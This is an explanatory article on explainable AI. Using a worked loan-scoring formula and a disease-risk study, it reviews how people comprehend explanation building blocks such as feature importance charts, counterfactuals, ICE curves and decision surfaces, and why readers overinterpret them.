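# How people perceive the parts of AI explanations, and how much they actually understand

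## The parts of an AI explanation and how people's grasp of them is measured

An AI explanation is information, in a form meant for people, about why an AI model produced a certain output or how the model works in general. A bank that refuses a loan on a model's advice might send the applicant a chart of the inputs that most affected the decision, or a sentence stating the income that would have been enough. Research on designing these explanations is called explainable AI (XAI), and very little of its large literature checks whether the explanations work for the people who read them. In *Fewer Than 1% of Explainable AI Papers Validate Explainability with Humans*, Suh, Hurley and colleagues (2025) searched a database of academic papers and found 18,254 on explainable AI, of which 128 (0.7%) had tested a method with people. They looked for signs of human testing only in titles and abstracts,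 so the true share is probably higher, though even ten times that share would be only 7%. Many of the 128 asked participants little more than whether the method seemed explainable.

A finished explanation system may combine several charts, some text and a way to ask follow-up questions, so when users come away with a wrong idea, it is hard to tell which part gave it to them. In *Helpful, Misleading or Confusing*, Small, Xuan and colleagues (2023) therefore asked how people perceive the simple parts that make up larger explanations, which they called building blocks. Their workshop position paper outlined a study and reported no results, but it did distinguish between the ways a person can grasp, or fail to grasp, a single block.

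### One refused loan, explained six ways

The simplest model in the paper is a formula with two inputs, which researchers call features:

f(x) = 0.7x₁ − 0.3x₂

Small and colleagues don't give the formula a real-world meaning, so suppose that x₁ is a loan applicant's income and x₂ is their debts, both in tens of thousands of euros, and that the bank lends whenever f is 0 or more. An applicant with x₁ = 2 and x₂ = 5 scores 1.4 − 1.5 = −0.1, which is just below the cutoff, so the bank refuses the loan.

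The **formula** can itself serve as a building block. It describes the model completely, so anyone willing to do the arithmetic can work out the answer for any applicant. For a decision tree, which sorts cases by a series of yes/no questions, a diagram of the questions serves the same purpose. But a realistic formula has many more terms, and many readers will not do the arithmetic.

**Global feature importance** summarizes the model as a bar chart of how much each feature matters across all cases. One common method takes the size of each weight, ignoring its sign, and scales the results to add up to 100%, which here gives income 70% and debts 30%. These percentages are accurate for the weights, but they leave out the signs, so a reader cannot tell from the chart that debts count against an applicant. The chart also doesn't show how much each feature mattered for this applicant, whose debts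 took off 1.5 points while income added only 1.4.

Even the 70/30 split depends on the unit used for debts. If debts are measured in thousands of euros instead of tens of thousands, x₂ becomes 50 and its weight becomes 0.03. Every applicant still gets the same score, but the chart now shows 96% to 4%. Rousseeuw (2024) warns about this problem in *Explainable Linear and Generalized Linear Models by the Predictions Plot*, using a formula for a car's horsepower in which length has by far the largest weight, mainly because it is measured in metres. The usual remedy is to rescale each feature by how much it varies in the data before comparing weights.

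**Local feature importance** concerns a single decision. For this applicant, the bars would be +1.4 for income and −1.5 for debts, which shows that debts affected the decision more than income did. These contributions are measured from zero, but other baselines are possible. SHAP, the widely used method that Lundberg and Lee introduced in *A Unified Approach to Interpreting Model Predictions* (2017), measures them from the average case. For a linear formula like this one, with features that vary independently, a feature's contribution is its weight times the difference between its value and the average value. If the average applicant has an income of 3 and debts of 2, income contributes 0.7 × (2 − 3) = −0.7 and debts contribute −0.3 × (5 − 2) = −0.9. Income now counts against the applicant, although it counted in their favor when measured from zero. Both sets of bars are correct. The first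 accounts for the difference between 0 and the applicant's score of −0.1, and the second for the difference between the average applicant's score of 1.5 and −0.1. A reader who doesn't know the baseline can't tell which difference the chart shows.

A **counterfactual** describes a small change to the input that would have changed the decision. For this applicant, it might be that the bank would have lent if x₁ had been 2.2. (The exact tipping point is 1.5 ÷ 0.7, or about 2.14.) *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell, 2017) brought the idea into the debate about automated decisions, with the example of a loan applicant on £30,000 who would have succeeded on £45,000. A counterfactual is short and gives a person something to aim for, but this one omits x₂, the feature that contributed more to the refusal. Debts of 4.6 would have worked just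 as well as an income of 2.2, and Wachter and colleagues point out that one decision can have several counterfactuals and that it may help to offer more than one. Their formal definition requires all other variables to stay constant, but the one-sentence version that an applicant would read leaves this out. An applicant who raises their income to 2.2 while their debts rise to 6 will score −0.26 and be refused again.

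Later experiments use some blocks that the 2023 paper does not draw. One is the **ICE curve** (individual conditional expectation), which Goldstein, Kapelner and colleagues (2013) proposed in *Peeking Inside the Black Box*. It shows how a model's prediction for a single case changes as one feature varies and the rest stay fixed. With debts held at 5, the curve for income is the straight line 0.7x₁ − 1.5. It has a slope of 0.7 and crosses zero near 2.14, so it contains the counterfactual as well as the prediction at every other income. It does not show the effect of changing debts. How far the curve applies to other people depends on the model. In a formula that adds its terms, everyone's income curve has the same shape, but its height depends on their debts. The curve for a person with debts of 1 would cross zero at about 0.43. Where features interact, the shape can also change. Goldstein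 and colleagues built an artificial data set in which the prediction rises with a feature for some cases and falls for the others, so the average over all cases is a nearly flat line that describes none of them.

A **decision surface** varies two features at once. With income on the horizontal axis and debts on the vertical, a straight line divides the plot into loans and refusals, and this applicant sits just across the line. Because the formula has only two features, the plot shows the entire model. With more features, the plot would hold the others fixed at one person's values and so hide their influence. If the model had a third feature whose value was 0 for this applicant, the plot would look the same whatever weight the model gave that feature.

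Two other blocks need no formula. A **highlight**, or saliency map, colours the parts of an image, a text or a time series that the model relied on. It is a form of local importance, and it shows where the model's evidence is but not what that evidence is. **Reasoning text**, a newer block, is the step-by-step text that a language model writes before its answer.

### Comprehension, confidence and contentment

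Small and colleagues proposed three measures of how people perceive and understand such blocks. Comprehension is the gap between the information in an explanation and what the reader takes from it. Confidence is how sure readers are that they have understood it. Contentment is how reliable and informative they find the explanation.

Comprehension divides into four cases, and the counterfactual about income can illustrate them all:

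- *Known knowns*: the reader sees that an income of 2.2 would have been enough.
- *Known unknowns*: the reader notices that the sentence gives no information about how much debts mattered.
- *Unknown knowns*: the sentence contains the answer, but the reader cannot work out from it what would have changed the decision.
- *Unknown unknowns*: the reader concludes that income was the main reason for the refusal, unaware that the sentence does not settle this.

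The paper counts known knowns and known unknowns as positive comprehension and the other two as negative. So a reader who can repeat every fact in an explanation may still have understood it badly. *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword* (Xuan, Small and colleagues, 2023), a follow-up study of 200 people, introduced the terms "explicated information" for what an explanation states and "unspecified information" for what it leaves open, though readers may think it is there.

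The position paper illustrates the measures with sample questions. A participant reads that a loan request was rejected because of the applicant's income of €42,000. They judge the statement that income was the strongest factor in this application as "true", "false", "can't say" or "don't know", and rate their confidence in that answer. They then judge a second statement, that raising the monthly repayment to €400 would change the decision, and rate how easy the explanation was to interpret. After that, the participant would see a different type of explanation for the same decision and go through the measures again.

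People who answer "don't know" are saying they don't know the answer, while people who answer "can't say" are saying the explanation doesn't contain it. The "can't say" option lets the test catch unknown unknowns. It is plainly the correct answer for the repayment statement, since the explanation does not mention repayments. The statement about income is harder. "Because of your income" names a cause without ranking it against others, so "can't say" is the strict answer, but many sensible people would take the phrase to mean the main cause and tick "true". The paper does not include an answer key.

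The loan formula shows how much the right answer depends on the block the reader sees. The answer key below assumes that the reader knows only what the block shows about the model's form, and that contributions are measured from zero.

| Block shown | "Debts weighed more than income in this refusal" | "An income of 3 would have secured the loan" |
|---|---|---|
| Formula | True | True |
| Global importance (70/30) | Can't say | Can't say |
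| Local importance (+1.4, −1.5) | True | Can't say |
| Counterfactual (income of 2.2) | Can't say | Can't say, strictly |
| ICE curve for income | Can't say | True |
| Decision surface | Can't say | True |

The word "strictly" is needed because the counterfactual covers only one point, 2.2, and a model could in principle lend at 2.2 and refuse at 3, though few people would expect a bank to do that. A researcher who marks "true" as wrong here is testing logic, while one who accepts it is giving readers credit for their general knowledge of loans. The two researchers would report different error rates for the same readers.

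Small and colleagues also worried that participants would draw on general knowledge. They considered setting the questions in an invented world, with participants choosing treatments for a sick extraterrestrial, so that nobody could rely on what they already knew about medicine. But people may not take an alien's health very seriously, and the researchers ultimately leaned towards realistic cases.

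### Feeling that one understands, and showing it

Small and colleagues never define the three adjectives in their title, and each could refer to a rating or to a test result. From here on they refer to test results, whatever ratings people give. A block is *helpful* if people who see it do better on questions or tasks with a known right answer. It is *misleading* if people draw wrong conclusions from it and are confident in them. It is *confusing* if people fail to work out what it states. One block can be helpful on one question and misleading on the next, as the counterfactual about income easily could be. Some researchers use "misleading" only for explanations that somebody has manipulated in order to deceive, and by that definition no block in the loan example would be misleading.

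Researchers measure perceived understanding by asking people to rate how well they think they understand, and tested understanding by having them answer questions or do tasks. *Critical Empirical Study on Black-box Explanations in AI* (John-Mathews, 2021) compared the two. Four groups of 100 French adults imagined that an algorithm had refused them a loan, and three of the groups received some explanation. Participants rated, from 1 to 7, whether they had the means to change their request to get the loan, then answered two questions about which changes would improve their chances. Common sense was of limited use because one right answer was to ask for more money, €3,500 instead of €1,500. With a chart of local importance, the average rating rose from 3.97 to 4.46, but the average number of right answers went from 0.49 to 0.55 out of two, a difference well within chance. The chart showed people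 which features mattered but not which values would have been better.

Ratings can also understate an improvement in understanding. In *Better Together?* (2024), most novices who examined explanations of an AI system rated their understanding the same before and after, yet said in conversation that it had improved. They had learned from the explanations how much there was to know, and so had raised their standard for "good understanding". The order of questions also matters. *Towards Human-centered Explainable AI* (2022), a survey of user studies, reports work in which people rated their understanding lower after having to apply it. Psychologists call the original overestimate the illusion of explanatory depth. John-Mathews asked for the ratings before the test questions for this sort of reason.

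Ratings are easy to collect and remain common. *Can AI Help Explain AI?* (2026) gave 128 people explanations written by a language model and measured perceived understanding and perceived trust, both of which rose. These ratings do not measure whether the participants could do anything new.

The most widely used test of understanding is forward simulation, in which people predict the model's output themselves. For a new applicant with an income of 3 and debts of 8, the formula gives 2.1 − 2.4 = −0.3, a refusal. Somebody who knows only that an income of 2.2 was enough last time will probably predict a loan. That person may understand the counterfactual perfectly and still not understand the model. *Explanation Navigator* (Xuan, Sokol and Hettiachchi, 2026) stresses this distinction, saying that most evaluations test whether people understand the model and far fewer test whether they understand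 the explanation itself.

A fair simulation test takes some care to build. Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, set out four precautions:

- The cases that people predict must differ from the cases with explanations, since some explanations give the output away.
- People must also make predictions without explanations, to provide a baseline.
- The model must be wrong as often as it is right on the test cases, or people will score well by giving the true answer and ignoring the model.
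- Everyone must answer every item, so that an explanation that covers only a few cases gains no advantage.

Hase and Bansal also used a variant called counterfactual simulation, in which people see a case and the model's output for it, then predict the output for an edited version of that case. They ran 39 tests with a small pool of trained undergraduates and compared the ratings people gave explanations with the correctness of their predictions. For text, a rating of 5 instead of 4 went with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 percentage points, and for tables of personal data, between −2.6 and +5.3. Both ranges include zero. Hase and Bansal note that this does not prove ratings are worthless. Still, anyone who wants to use ratings in place of a test has to show that the two are linked.

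Some researchers now use language models instead of people to make the predictions. In *Not All Explanations Simulate Equally*, Hong and Roth (2026) had one language model predict another's answers to questions about a passage, with and without an explanation of an earlier answer. Reasoning text raised the share of predictions that exactly matched by 18 to 24 percentage points, while naming the most important words barely raised it. This method is useful for measuring how much information an explanation carries, but it doesn't measure how much people get out of it, because a person, unlike a language model, might tire of a long text or skim it.

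Faithfulness, or correctness, is how accurately an explanation reflects what the model does, regardless of how readers understand it. Baer, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Explanation Correctness Matter?*, describe two common ways to estimate it. One removes the features that an explanation marks as important and checks whether the model's predictions get worse. The other uses artificial data in which the researcher has chosen which feature decides the outcome, and checks whether the explanation identifies that feature. The loan formula needs neither test, because every block comes directly from the formula and is therefore faithful. Small and colleagues planned to use only explanations of this kind, which means that an unfaithful explanation cannot be the cause of a reader's mistake. The 70/30 chart is entirely faithful, but a reader who concludes from it that income caused this application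 to be rejected is still mistaken.

### Testing the parts as well as the whole

Sokol, who co-wrote the position paper, later argued with Vogt that the whole field should organise its testing around the parts of an explanation. *What Does Evaluation of Explainable Artificial Intelligence Actually Tell Us?* (Sokol and Vogt, 2024) starts from the observation that explanation systems are modular even when researchers treat them as one piece. An algorithm extracts a finding from a model, a chart or sentence presents it, and some form of communication brings it to the user. If a study tests only the finished system and people do badly, nobody can tell whether the finding was false, the presentation unclear or the delivery clumsy.

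Sokol and Vogt base their approach on software engineering, where programmers test each component alone, then in groups, then as a complete application, and finally against what the users need. A computer can check whether an algorithm's numbers match the model, but finding out whether people understand a chart requires testing it with people, in the setting where it will be used, because the results often don't hold in other settings. Sokol and Vogt doubt that language models can replace people in these tests. Keeping the two kinds of test separate also helps distinguish explanations that are correct but not understood, which are wasted effort, from those that are understood but incorrect, which can do harm.

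Blocks that pass their separate tests may still cause problems when combined. Suppose the loan example's 70/30 chart and its counterfactual about income appear on one screen. Both are faithful, and a reader might understand either one well alone, but together they draw so much attention to income that hardly anyone would think to ask about debts. Tests of single blocks would miss this, and Sokol and Vogt also want tests of combinations.

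The weaker part of Sokol and Vogt's case is their claim that a new method for producing counterfactuals needs only algorithmic checks, because people have already tested this type of explanation thoroughly. They cite Tim Miller's 2019 review of social science research on explanation. Such a review can show that people like to explain things by contrast with what might have happened, but it is much less clear that it shows what a refused applicant will conclude from one sentence about income. The claim is also in tension with their own warning that results from one setting may not hold in another. In John-Mathews's experiment, people who received counterfactuals about the size and length of their loan were worse at predicting the effect of other changes than people who received no explanation, averaging 0.56 right answers out of two compared with 0.78.

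## Four ways of explaining a disease-risk model, tested on 200 people

Small and colleagues' outline led to a full experiment later in 2023, about disease risk instead of loans. In *Comprehension Is a Double-Edged Sword*, Xuan and colleagues showed 200 people four building blocks and tested them on each with two statements, one about explicated information, which the block gives, and one about unspecified information, which it leaves open. People did fairly well on the explicated information but badly on the unspecified information, mostly no better than chance. The researchers also concluded that the explanations people understand most easily mislead them most, but their data only partly support this.

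### The design

Each participant saw explanations of either a logistic regression or a decision tree. A logistic regression works much like the loan formula. It multiplies each feature by a weight, adds up the results and converts the total into a probability. Both models sorted patients into high and low risk of a disease. The regression used seven features, including blood glucose, insulin, blood pressure, age and body mass index (BMI), while the tree used only three of the seven.

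Each participant saw four blocks in random order: a chart of global feature importance, a decision surface for glucose and BMI, a counterfactual that changed the same two features, and the model itself, shown as a formula or a tree diagram. Somebody who has studied the formula knows everything about the model and could use that knowledge on the next block. To prevent this, Xuan and colleagues presented each block as belonging to a different model, which diagnosed a different disease (diabetes, heart disease, kidney disease or bowel disease) in a different patient. This seems to have worked. Average scores were about the same whether a block came first or last, and people who saw the model itself first did not do consistently better on the other three.

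In each block, participants saw the patient's measurements, the model's prediction and the explanation, with a short note on how to read it. According to the note for the importance chart, the chart showed how important each measurement was overall, and higher values meant more important. The test statements were on the same page, so nobody had to rely on memory.

As Small and colleagues had planned, all the explanations came directly from the models and were faithful. The mistakes therefore came from how participants read the explanations, or from the questions.

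Most participants were laypeople, as the researchers intended. About 70% had no background in science, technology, engineering or mathematics, and 79% reported no or negligible knowledge of machine learning algorithms, although 64% had at least a bachelor's degree. They averaged 2.46 out of 4 on a short standard test of graph reading, slightly above the 2.2 averaged by an earlier US sample. The survey took 13 minutes on average, which leaves at most about three minutes for each explanation. That is not long for a seven-term formula, though it may be longer than most people would spend on an explanation sent with a hospital letter.

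### What the statements asked

For explicated information, Xuan and colleagues wrote a true statement and a false one about each block, and each person judged one of the two. For unspecified information, they wrote one statement per block, and the right answer was always "cannot tell".

The importance chart for the logistic regression shows that the model uses all seven measurements and that glucose matters most, so a statement to that effect is true. The unspecified statement was that increasing a person's BMI and insulin would increase the predicted risk. Like the 70/30 chart in the loan example, this chart shows how much a feature matters but not whether increasing it raises or lowers the prediction, so a reader cannot tell whether the statement is true.

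People could use the decision surface to look up whether a glucose of 150 and a BMI of 40 would move a patient from low risk to high. They also had to judge whether BMI and glucose were "the MOST influential factors (among all 7 factors)" in this patient's result. The plot holds the other five factors fixed, so people couldn't tell from it whether age, for example, had contributed more than BMI or glucose.

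After seeing the counterfactual, people judged the same sentence about BMI and glucose. They could not tell from this explanation either whether the sentence was true, just as the refused loan applicant could not tell from the counterfactual about income that debts had the larger effect.

The statement about the formula was that increasing a person's blood pressure and BMI would decrease the predicted risk. Here the reader has the complete model, but the statement doesn't give the size of either increase. "Cannot tell" is the right answer if the two weights have opposite signs. The weights in the loan formula do, so raising income and debts by 1 each adds 0.4 to the score, but raising income by 1 and debts by 3 subtracts 0.2. For the decision tree, the unspecified statement was that blood pressure had the most impact on the patient's result. A tree diagram shows which questions led to a result,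 but there is no single agreed way to rank them by impact.

### How people scored

The table shows the share of people who judged each kind of statement correctly. It also shows how they rated each block, on seven-point scales, for being easy to understand and sufficiently detailed. It gives these ratings as differences from the average for the model itself.

| Block | Explicated information | Unspecified information | Easy to understand | Sufficiently detailed |
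|---|---|---|---|---|
| Decision surface | 0.85 | about 0.24 | +2.26 | +0.63 |
| Feature importance | 0.68 | about 0.20 | +1.79 | +0.40 |
| Counterfactual | 0.53 | 0.39 | +1.39 | −0.44 |
| Model itself | 0.50 | about 0.27 | 0 | 0 |

The three approximate figures are calculated from the counterfactual's 0.39 and the researchers' regression coefficients, and should be accurate to within a percentage point or two.

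Each statement had three possible answers, so random guessing would get a third of them right. People did better than that on explicated information with all four blocks, but that standard is lenient. A reader who assumed that every statement was either true or false could get half of the explicated ones right by guessing. People did no better than that with the model itself and hardly better with the counterfactual, so only the two graphical blocks clearly conveyed their contents.

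That same reader would get every unspecified statement wrong, and many participants seem to have answered this way. With the importance chart and the decision surface, participants did clearly worse than random guessing. With the model itself, they also scored below the one-third expected from guessing, but the difference is small enough that it could be due to chance. The counterfactual scored highest, at 0.39, but even that is not reliably better than guessing, since with 200 people the margin of error runs from about 0.32 to 0.46. Six people in ten got the answer wrong with the counterfactual, compared with seven or eight in ten with the other explanations.

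People were somewhat better at noticing what was missing when the model was a logistic regression than when it was a tree. The counterfactual's lead also looks less general in a rough breakdown by model, based on the study's regression coefficients. With the tree, about 39% answered correctly after the counterfactual and 22% after the diagram. With the logistic regression, the shares were about 39% and 33%. This difference between the models could be due to chance or to the statements, since the one about the tree concerned blood pressure's impact and the one about the formula concerned the direction of a combined change.

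### Do easy explanations mislead more?

The blocks ranked in the same order on ratings of ease as on scores for explicated information: decision surface, feature importance, counterfactual, model itself. So when people called a block easy, they were generally right that they could read it. This is a better result for ratings than Hase and Bansal found, although it is based on averages for four blocks, not ratings of individual explanations.

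Xuan and colleagues' results don't clearly support their headline claim that easier blocks are also more misleading. People found the model itself by far the hardest block, yet only about 27% recognised what it left unspecified, compared with 24% for the decision surface, the easiest block. In a regression with the model as the baseline, neither the decision surface nor the importance chart differed significantly from it on this measure. The counterfactual, which was of middling difficulty, misled people significantly less than the model did.

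A non-significant result does not rule out a difference. With the importance chart, the odds of a correct answer could plausibly be anywhere from 0.4 to 1.1 times the odds with the model itself, so the chart could be considerably worse. There is strong evidence that the counterfactual did better than the decision surface and the importance chart (p < 0.001 for both). The evidence that it did better than the model itself is weaker (p = 0.02), and that difference would not be significant after the usual correction for six comparisons among four blocks.

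Xuan and colleagues also compared the two scores within each block. From explicated to unspecified information, the score dropped by about 61 percentage points for the decision surface, 48 for the importance chart, 23 for the model itself and 14 for the counterfactual. These drops support the headline claim less strongly than they appear to, since a high starting score can be enough to produce a large drop. The drop was much bigger for the decision surface than for the model itself mainly because 35 percentage points more people could read the decision surface, and people were hardly any more likely to overinterpret it.

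The "double-edged sword" of the title might also apply to individuals, if understanding an explanation made a person more likely to read too much into it. The people who did best on explicated information should then have done worst on unspecified information. Xuan and colleagues compared people who got from zero to four of the explicated statements right and found no significant difference in how they did on the unspecified ones (p = 0.10). The tests for single blocks point the same way. If a person's two answers about the decision surface were unrelated, about 136 of the 200 people would get exactly one right, which is almost exactly the number implied by the published test statistic. Good readers overinterpreted the charts about as often as poor readers did, which suggests that teaching people to read the charts would not be enough to prevent overinterpretation.

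Ratings of detail fit the pattern of misreading better than ratings of ease. People rated the decision surface and the importance chart as the most sufficiently detailed, followed by the model's formula and then the counterfactual. They were best at spotting the limits of the counterfactual and next best with the formula. Perhaps people are more willing to answer "cannot tell" when they already feel that an explanation is leaving something out. The formula doesn't fit this idea well, because it leaves nothing out and people still rated it as less sufficiently detailed than the importance chart, though they may have been rating how much they got from it. Four blocks are far too few to settle the matter, but a designer who took the headline finding at face value might make explanations harder to read, and showing more clearly what they leave out could be a more promising change.

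### Confidence

Participants also rated their confidence in each answer on a scale up to 100. The average was 72.4 for explicated information and 66.7 for unspecified information. This gap is far too consistent to be chance, so people did sense some difference. But their confidence fell by less than 6 points, while the share of correct answers fell from 64% to about 28%.

With the importance chart, people were about as sure of the direction of an effect, which the chart doesn't show, as they were of the heights of its bars. The difference in confidence between the two statements was not significant. This is the clearest case in the study of a misleading block, meaning one from which people confidently draw wrong conclusions. The model itself is a better example of a confusing block, since people did no better than chance at working out what it shows.

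On explicated information, people who answered correctly were more confident than people who didn't, in all four blocks. On unspecified information, people who answered correctly were less confident. Xuan and colleagues take this to mean that people who misread the explanations were overconfident, while those who saw the explanations' limits were suitably cautious.

Some of the correct answers on unspecified information may have come from people who were simply unsure. "Cannot tell" is the right answer for somebody who understands what a chart leaves out, but it is also a natural choice for somebody who is confused. Small and colleagues' original plan had a separate "don't know" answer to distinguish these two groups. If unsure people did choose "cannot tell", that would help explain the low confidence, and the true rate of recognising limits would be even lower than the scores suggest. But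 this can't be the full explanation. If confused people had chosen "cannot tell" in large numbers, the model itself should have had the highest score on unspecified information, and it scored well below the counterfactual.

### How much depends on the wording

Each score for unspecified information is based on one statement per block and model. A local explanation leaves too much unspecified to test all of it, so Xuan and colleagues asked only about features, because all four blocks contain information about them. They acknowledge that this limits the scope of the results. An expert in explainable AI advised on the wording, and the researchers revised it over several pilot studies to make the statements similar and about equally hard to judge.

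They also looked for things readers were likely to infer wrongly. This is a sensible way to find out whether people misread these blocks, but it means the scores do not measure how often they do so in general. A statement about something the explanation never mentions, like the monthly repayment in Small and colleagues' sample questions, would probably mislead far fewer people.

The decision surface and the counterfactual offer the fairest comparison in the study because both came with the same sentence about BMI and glucose. About 24% of participants judged the sentence correctly after the decision surface and 39% after the counterfactual. The test statistic for this comparison implies that only about 50 of the 200 people were right one time and wrong the other, when the number would have been closer to 90 if their two answers had been unrelated. Roughly 110 people were wrong both times.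 It seems that many participants responded to the sentence itself or remembered their earlier answer, and that the type of explanation changed the answers of only a minority.

General knowledge may also have influenced the answers. After seeing the importance chart for the tree, people had to judge whether a higher BMI and age would increase the predicted risk of disease. Most people would expect so from general medical knowledge, and it may well be true of the model. Someone who ticked "true" went beyond the chart but did not necessarily form a false belief about the model. Small and colleagues had considered setting their questions on another planet to avoid this problem. It probably affects the importance chart most, because its unspecified statements match common medical advice. That chart also had the lowest score.

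The study also lacks a group that judged the same statements without any explanation. Such a group would show how many people call the sentence about BMI and glucose true before seeing a plot or a counterfactual. It would also help to measure a general reluctance to answer "cannot tell". People usually expect survey questions to have answers, and the page had just presented an explanation as if it were the relevant evidence. If that reluctance is strong, it would lower the scores for all four blocks and make the average levels suspect. The comparisons between blocks would be much less suspect, because the reluctance would not explain why the counterfactual did better than the others.

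Those comparisons mix content with format, because each block came in its usual form. The importance scores were a bar chart, the decision surface was a coloured plot, the counterfactual was text and the model was a formula or a diagram. When people read the plot better than the counterfactual, the cause could be what the plot contains or the fact that it is a picture. A version of the study with the importance scores written as a sentence, or the counterfactual drawn as an arrow on a chart, could separate the two. Xuan and colleagues' approach does test the blocks as people are likely to see them.

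The explicated statements also differed in difficulty, despite the pilots. For the decision surface, people had to find a point on a plot. For the counterfactual, the true statement was that the result "would NOT have changed" if the patient's glucose were 160 and BMI 35. People had to handle a negative inside a hypothetical and reason from the counterfactual's values to different ones, since the result does change at the counterfactual's own values. This works if they know that a counterfactual describes the smallest sufficient change, or if they assume that risk rises steadily with glucose and BMI. A reader who makes neither assumption could defend "cannot tell" under the study's strict standard for unspecified information. The counterfactual's 0.53 may therefore understate how many people understood the sentence they had read.

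None of these objections eliminates the main result. Even if half of the people who misread the importance chart were only relying on what they knew about BMI, a large share of the sample would still have thought the chart contained information it doesn't. Xuan and colleagues (2026) attribute such errors to assumptions that readers add to an explanation so that it answers their own question.

In response to the 2023 results, Xuan, Sokol and colleagues (2025) suggest in *Leveraging Complementary AI Explanations to Mitigate Misunderstanding in XAI* that explanations be shown in pairs, with the second chosen to prevent the mistake people tend to make about the first. If readers infer from a counterfactual which features mattered most, a chart of local importance beside it can show them which ones actually did. For the refused loan applicant, the bars of +1.4 and −1.5 would show that debts had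 the larger effect, while the counterfactual would show that a higher income would still have been enough for approval.

Xuan and colleagues doubt that warnings alone would prevent misreadings, because an explanation leaves too many questions open to list. They also argue that paired explanations should overlap, but only a little. A counterfactual and a chart of global importance have so little in common that readers may struggle to connect them, whereas a counterfactual and a set of decision rules largely repeat each other. They define the gain from a second explanation as the information it contains minus the information it shares with the first. They offer only rough ways to measure that information, such as an explanation's length or its number of features, so for now the formula is mainly a way to think about which explanations to pair. A second explanation also leaves questions open.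 Local importance, by the researchers' own list, doesn't show how features interact or which ones matter across all patients. They left it to later studies to test whether people who see a pair misread less than people who see one explanation with a warning.

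## Why readers draw conclusions an explanation does not support, and what corrects them

Xuan and colleagues ran a similar test in *Explanation Navigator* (2026). They gave some people a chatbot that warned them whenever a chart couldn't answer their question, and gave others a chatbot that also showed a second chart with the answer. The warning helped, and the warning with the second chart helped much more. Before the experiment, the researchers interviewed nine people to find out how readers reach conclusions an explanation doesn't support.

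### Nine interviews about one credit score

The nine participants had no formal training in machine learning, and all had applied for a credit card. In interviews of 70 to 90 minutes, they looked at the case of Alex, who had asked for a higher credit limit. A neural network had given him a score of 31, and he needed 50. The network used six features, including the percentage of repayments he had made on time and the number of loans he had held.

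Participants saw three explanations of the score, one at a time: a chart of local importance, a counterfactual and a set of ICE curves. They studied each one for two minutes, then answered four questions using only that explanation and described how they had reached each answer. No explanation contained the answers to all four questions. The table shows which questions each explanation answers and, for the others, how many of the nine participants still drew an answer from it.

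| Question about Alex | Local importance | Counterfactual | ICE curves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which three features had the biggest impact on his score? | Answerable | 7 of 9 | 9 of 9 |
| Did this feature's current value help or hurt him? | Answerable | 4 of 9 | 6 of 9 |
| Would a higher value raise or lower his score? | 4 of 9 | 1 of 9 | Answerable |
| What could he change to reach 50? | 3 of 9 | Answerable | Answerable |

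People generally found the answer when the explanation contained it, but they rarely noticed when it was missing and instead relied on an assumption about how the explanation worked. All nine participants also assumed that the trends in Alex's ICE curves would hold for other applicants.

The assumptions were sensible guesses, but the loan example shows how they go wrong. Four people thought the importance chart showed which way to change a feature. One of them reasoned that the features with negative bars must have low values and needed to go up. For the refused loan applicant, measured against the average applicant, the bars for income and debts are −0.7 and −0.9. Both are negative, but the score rises with income and falls with debts, so raising the applicant's debts would lower the score.

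Looking at many such charts at once does not necessarily help. *We Need Explanation Cards to Connect Explanation Algorithms to the Real World* (Günther, Szabados and colleagues, 2026) shows that a heart patient's predicted risk can fall with age even when a plot of the SHAP values for age across many patients rises. A doctor looking at that plot might wrongly conclude that the model would predict a higher risk if the patient were older. A change in age can also change the SHAP values of other features, such as chest pain during exercise, and the plot for age does not show those changes. The plot reliably shows how the prediction changes with age only if the model is additive, meaning that it adds up a separate term for each feature, as the loan formula does.

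The steepness of an ICE curve is an unreliable guide to a feature's importance, even for an additive model. One participant assumed that the feature with the steepest curve had affected Alex's score the most. In the loan formula, income has the steeper line, at 0.7 against 0.3, but debts had the larger effect on the refusal with either baseline. The slope shows how much one more unit would change the output, but a feature's contribution also depends on how far its value is from the baseline, and this applicant had a lot of debt.

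Seven people assumed that the features named in the counterfactual were the most important ones, a mistake the refused loan applicant could easily make about income. Four people assumed that a feature that had to increase had been lowering the score. For the applicant's income, whether this is right depends on the baseline, which the counterfactual doesn't include.

The researchers also accepted one kind of answer that assumes the model is additive. To get Alex to 50, all nine people combined the effects of changing several features, reading each effect from its own ICE curve. A neural network need not be additive, and the curves don't show whether this one was. In the later experiment, Xuan and colleagues asked for a single feature to change, which avoids the problem.

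Nine people are too few to show how common each mistake is, and questions that seem to expect an answer may have encouraged guessing here too. The interviews are useful because people explained the reasoning behind their answers.

### What makes an explanation leaky

Xuan and colleagues call such explanations leaky, a term they borrow from programming. For example, a network drive lets people use files on a distant computer as if they were on their own, without knowing anything about networks. When the connection drops, the hidden detail leaks, and the files behave in ways that make sense only to somebody who knows about the network.

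An explanation leaks when it hides something readers need to know to judge whether a conclusion is sound. The hidden detail might be the baseline in a local importance chart, or the fact that the other features stay fixed in an ICE curve. Readers who don't know the detail substitute their own assumption, usually without realising it.

Every explanation has limited scope, but that does not always lead readers to unsupported conclusions. Alex's ICE curves cover only some of the facts about the model. This causes no trouble for a reader who wants to know what paying on time more often would do, but a reader who wants to know which feature mattered most draws a conclusion the curves do not support.

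Leakiness is also different from cognitive bias. A tendency to favour evidence that fits one's beliefs may affect which assumption a reader makes, but the assumption does harm only when the answer depends on something the chart doesn't show. An equally biased reader could still be right about a question the chart does answer. *Why Do Explanations Fail?* (Bove, Laugel and colleagues, 2024) had already separated failures that come from the system from those that come from the user, and leakiness describes how the two combine.

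Every explanation leaves something out and so leaks for some question, which means that calling an explanation leaky says little unless we know what readers will ask. The more useful idea is that a question can reveal a mistake the reader hasn't noticed. For example, someone who looks at ICE curves and asks which feature is most important may well believe that the curves show it.

### Why a dashboard and a chatbot left the misreadings in place

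Giving participants the missing information did not reliably change their minds. In the second part of the interviews, they saw a dashboard with all three explanations, which together answered all four questions. They tended to settle on one explanation that they found intuitive and use it for everything.

One participant ranked the features by their ICE curves, saw that the importance chart seemed to agree, and took this as confirmation that ICE curves show importance. The same features will often have steep curves and long bars, so a reader can make this mistake for a long time without seeing a case that exposes it. Another participant could not understand the increases and decreases in the importance chart, ignored it, and kept using the ICE curves for questions that can't be answered with them.

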